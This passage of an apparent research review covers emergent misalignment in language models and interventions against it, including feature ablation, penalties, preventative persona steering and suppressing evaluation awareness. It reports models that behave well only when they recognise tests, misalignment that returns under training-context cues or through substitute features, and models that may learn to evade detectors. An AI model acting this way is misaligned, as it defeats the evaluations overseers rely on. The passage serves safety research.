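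*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also treats the malicious persona as a possible shortcut, and finds that the fine-tuning method affects whether a model uses it. When the training data were covertly rather than openly bad, misalignment spread to other topics only under a method that limited how much the model could change.

Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across repeated runs. It usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it.

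### Projecting a concept out during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. They then fine-tune the model while projecting those directions out of its activations, with the same kind of subtraction as in INLP. Finally, they run the finished model without the projection. (SHIFT, by contrast, keeps the unwanted features switched off whenever the model runs.)

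During training, anything that earlier layers write along these directions is removed before later layers can use it. Strengthening the concept along these directions can't improve the model's answers, so gradient descent doesn't strengthen it. The model keeps what it learned about the concept before fine-tuning, and can use it again once the projection is turned off. But training still rewards the same answers, and the model can produce them using any direction that the researchers didn't remove.

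Casademunt and colleagues found that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models. Nadaf tested CAFT's projection step on another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions found before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same responses twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave four main directions for each of four subjects, and these directions overlapped strongly between subjects.

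Projecting out the shared directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf instead added the persona directions to the original model's activations, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, so the directions influence this behaviour.

However, the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving the kind of bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this score and the misalignment rate both came from the same judge's ratings of alignment, so anything that improved the model's answers in general would lower both. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection learned its task fully, but the experiment still doesn't show that projection can separate a narrow bad habit from a general one. The simplest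 reading is that the model needed these directions to give bad advice at all, and developed no substitute for them during that training run.

The projection's effect also depends on where it is applied. Nadaf applied it to the weight updates instead, so that the weights couldn't change along the same directions. The model still learned the bad advice about as well as usual, and 26.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the projection.

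### Blocking 20 features, then training for longer

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) preserved the narrow task much better by penalising changes to a few features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 to compare the original and misaligned models.

They shortlisted the features whose activity had changed most and tested each one in both directions. Pushing the feature in the original model had to cause misaligned answers, and pushing it the other way in the misaligned model had to reduce them. They kept the 20 features with the most reliable effects and fine-tuned the original model again. For features that rise with misalignment, the new training loss was, in simplified form,

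$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text. A matching term covers features that fall with misalignment. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the 20th, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence.

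Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data, such as incorrect legal advice and insecure code. At one setting, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalising 20 random features had no such effect.

These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the penalty in place, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. They considered three explanations.

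Misalignment may have returned because the features had changed their meaning, so the penalty no longer covered the intended concepts. The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Another possible explanation is that training changed the layers after the 20th in a way that bypassed the penalty, but misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.

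The remaining explanation was that the model had other ways to represent the same behaviour at or before layer 20. Three results support it:

- Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's while the model wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment.
- A new search at layer 20 found further features that could control the behaviour.
- Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during the longer training.

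This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model can get around the removal of an unwanted internal feature. It is less clear whether the model replaced the old features with new ones. The features from the second search might also contribute to misalignment in a model fine-tuned without the penalty, where the 20 stronger features would mask their effect. To find out, researchers would have to compare the influence of these features in models trained for the same length of time with and without the penalty.

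Two results hint at such redundancy. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied how many of the 20 features they penalised, misalignment fell sharply only at about 13, and the three features added at that point didn't fully explain the drop. Similarly, in Alavi's images with several shortcuts, correcting only some of the shortcuts had little effect on the worst-performing group.

### Adding the unwanted direction during training

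Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed almost the opposite approach in "Persona Vectors" (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. To find one for "evil", researchers give the model the same questions with an evil system prompt and a helpful one. They average its activations over each set of answers and subtract:

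$$e = \bar h_{\text{evil}} - \bar h_{\text{helpful}}$$

In preventative steering, they add this vector during fine-tuning:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

Here $h$ stands for the model's activations and $\alpha$ sets the vector's strength. The researchers remove the vector when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Kaczér and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which the weights move away from the trait to compensate for the vector.

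A small example shows how both can happen, and how steering differs from projection. Suppose fitting the training data requires a trait level of 1, which the model can produce through the persona direction, with weight $a$, or through another feature, with weight $b$. Steering adds $\alpha$ during training, so the trait level is $a+b+\alpha$. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes them at the same rate until the trait level is 1.

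| Change during training | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | Trait level without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Project out the persona direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the vector, $\alpha=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the vector, $\alpha=2$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Subtract the vector, $\alpha=-1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Projection blocks one route to the trait but leaves the full pressure to learn it, so the model learns it through the other feature instead. Adding the right amount of the vector removes the pressure on both routes. Adding too much pushes the model away from the trait, and subtracting the vector makes the model learn more of it.

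Something like the last row happened in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, which Nadaf describes. Steering a model away from the misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 24% to 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

### How well preventative steering works

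Real models don't follow the example exactly. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, this raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores with the strongest steering they tried. Its last column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

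| Model | Trait | Trait score with strongest steering | Harmful requests answered, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8% → 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91% → 6% |

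Steering only partly prevented the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusals more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage.

Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the score for harmful answers on another fell from 67% to 61%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of runs, so they would not have revealed these changes in safety. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

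Kaczér and colleagues tested adding an "evil" vector during training to prevent emergent misalignment. In fine-tuning on example answers, it was very good at preventing misalignment, and the models' answers stayed coherent. But it also interfered with learning the narrow bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it could stop a model from learning the task at all, possibly because the model learns from its own answers, which the vector distorts.

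The alternative is to let the model learn the trait and suppress it afterwards by subtracting the vector whenever the model runs. Tang and colleagues reduced trait scores to below 6% by subtracting the vector. But they did this on the original models, which hadn't been fine-tuned to show the traits, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. In one case, the subtraction also reduced the coherence of Llama's answers to 40%.

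Suppression has only partly worked on models that were already misaligned. When Nadaf projected out the persona directions after fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell by 36%, compared with 100% when the projection was applied during training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Two ways of steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. An honesty test alone would have made the repair look complete, because steering raised the model's score from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%.

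### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines common remedies, including further fine-tuning on harmless data and inoculation prompting, which adds to the training data a prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem more acceptable. The treated models behaved well when asked simple questions, such as how to make money quickly, but the broad misalignment came back when cues from the training context were added to the questions.

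The remedy leaves the old behaviour in place but ties it to a narrower set of prompts, which is different from substitution. Average misalignment on a standard list of questions can't reveal the remaining behaviour, just as average accuracy can't reveal failure on a rare group of images.

Nadaf found a similar problem after editing a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions. Injecting those directions brought the misalignment back at the same small dose in the edited model as in the unedited one. When Nadaf searched the edited model for the persona directions again, about 97% of what the search found lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. A prompt that invited bad behaviour also made misaligned answers more likely again. But the directions the edit removed barely overlapped with those that fine-tuning had used to write the behaviour, so the edit probably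 targeted the wrong weights, and a better-aimed one might do more.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Good behaviour can also depend on a removable cue. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, that recognition acts as a shortcut, and the test results won't predict how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Anthropic investigated this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was unusually good at recognising them. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers found that features related to evaluations became active more often as the model's later training progressed. They then steered against these features, and against directions found by contrasting prompts that described a scenario as real with prompts that described it as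 fictional.

The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some conditions it gave more misaligned responses, with the rate rising from 0% to roughly 8%. Some of its original good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

Results were more mixed for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on the model, reports that suppressing signs of test recognition and related concepts made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

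These experiments resemble the edit test for images, but the steering may have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. Tang and colleagues' hallucination vector also changed refusals, and a direction for test recognition could likewise overlap with caution about harmful requests. If so, suppressing it would increase cooperation with misuse even in a model that treated tests and real use alike. Steering with unrelated directions of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

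Researchers also can't rely on a model's answers to show that it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to translate activations into text. When they applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the activations suggested that the model recognised a test but its answers never mentioned it.

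### From shortcuts to misaligned heuristics

Research on shortcuts suggests that patching misaligned heuristics may not fix a model. Several heuristics may fit the same training reward, and interpretability will find only some of them. Removing those doesn't change the reward, so further training may favour another that still earns it. Each step of this argument holds in some cases and fails in others.

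The safest premise is that several heuristics can fit the same reward. Lin and colleagues proved the equivalent claim for labels, and emergent misalignment is an example in language models, since a narrow habit and a general persona both fit the bad advice. But the number of heuristics that fit the reward matters less than how easily a model can learn each one. In Nadaf's experiment, the model didn't learn another way to give bad advice when the persona directions were missing. Emergent misalignment is also rare among open models, which shows that training doesn't always select the broad solution, even when it is available.

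Whether interpretability finds only some of a model's heuristics depends on how complete its explanations are. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult. The team's newer tools, including ones that translate activations into text, already help it monitor models and investigate bad behaviour, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

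In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In one image model with an improved architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is right, understanding individual neurons doesn't guarantee finding every heuristic, because a heuristic can depend on many neurons working together, each of which might look harmless by itself. For now, developers should assume that they have found only some of the heuristics, since blocking 20 features wasn't enough in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's work, even though those features had passed a careful causal test.

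Ablation, CAFT and the feature penalty leave the reward unchanged, but not every remedy does. Preventative steering supplies the trait during training, which reduces the pressure to learn it by any route. Adding data changes the pressure directly. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful answers into the bad fine-tuning data, choosing those that misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did. They also removed refusals, which had made the models less coherent. This gave the best overall results of the methods they compared, and the models could still learn both the narrow bad task and harmless ones. The added answers make the unwanted solution fit the training data less well, as balancing the groups does in an image dataset.

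The last step, from an unchanged reward to a new heuristic, requires further training. If developers ablate a feature in a finished model without training it further, the model can't learn a replacement, though it may still fail through lost support or self-repair. Results with further training are mixed. In the *BLOCK-EM* experiment, misalignment returned after several passes through the data. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a penalty for drifting from the original model prevents emergent misalignment only while it is applied, and that a little training without it brings the misalignment back. But classifiers treated with SHIFT did not go back to using gender when researchers retrained them, even though gender still predicted every label.

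A model may also replace a misaligned heuristic with the rule its developers intended, as with the bird photographs, if that rule earns the reward and is easy enough to learn. This can't happen in most emergent-misalignment experiments, because the training data reward bad advice over good. These experiments are therefore a harsher test than ordinary training, where honest work usually earns reward too.

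Developers also need a way to check which of these has happened. If they keep training until a detector no longer finds the heuristic, the model may learn to evade the detector while still using the heuristic. A good score on the measure that guided the correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked, as with reward models corrected for length.
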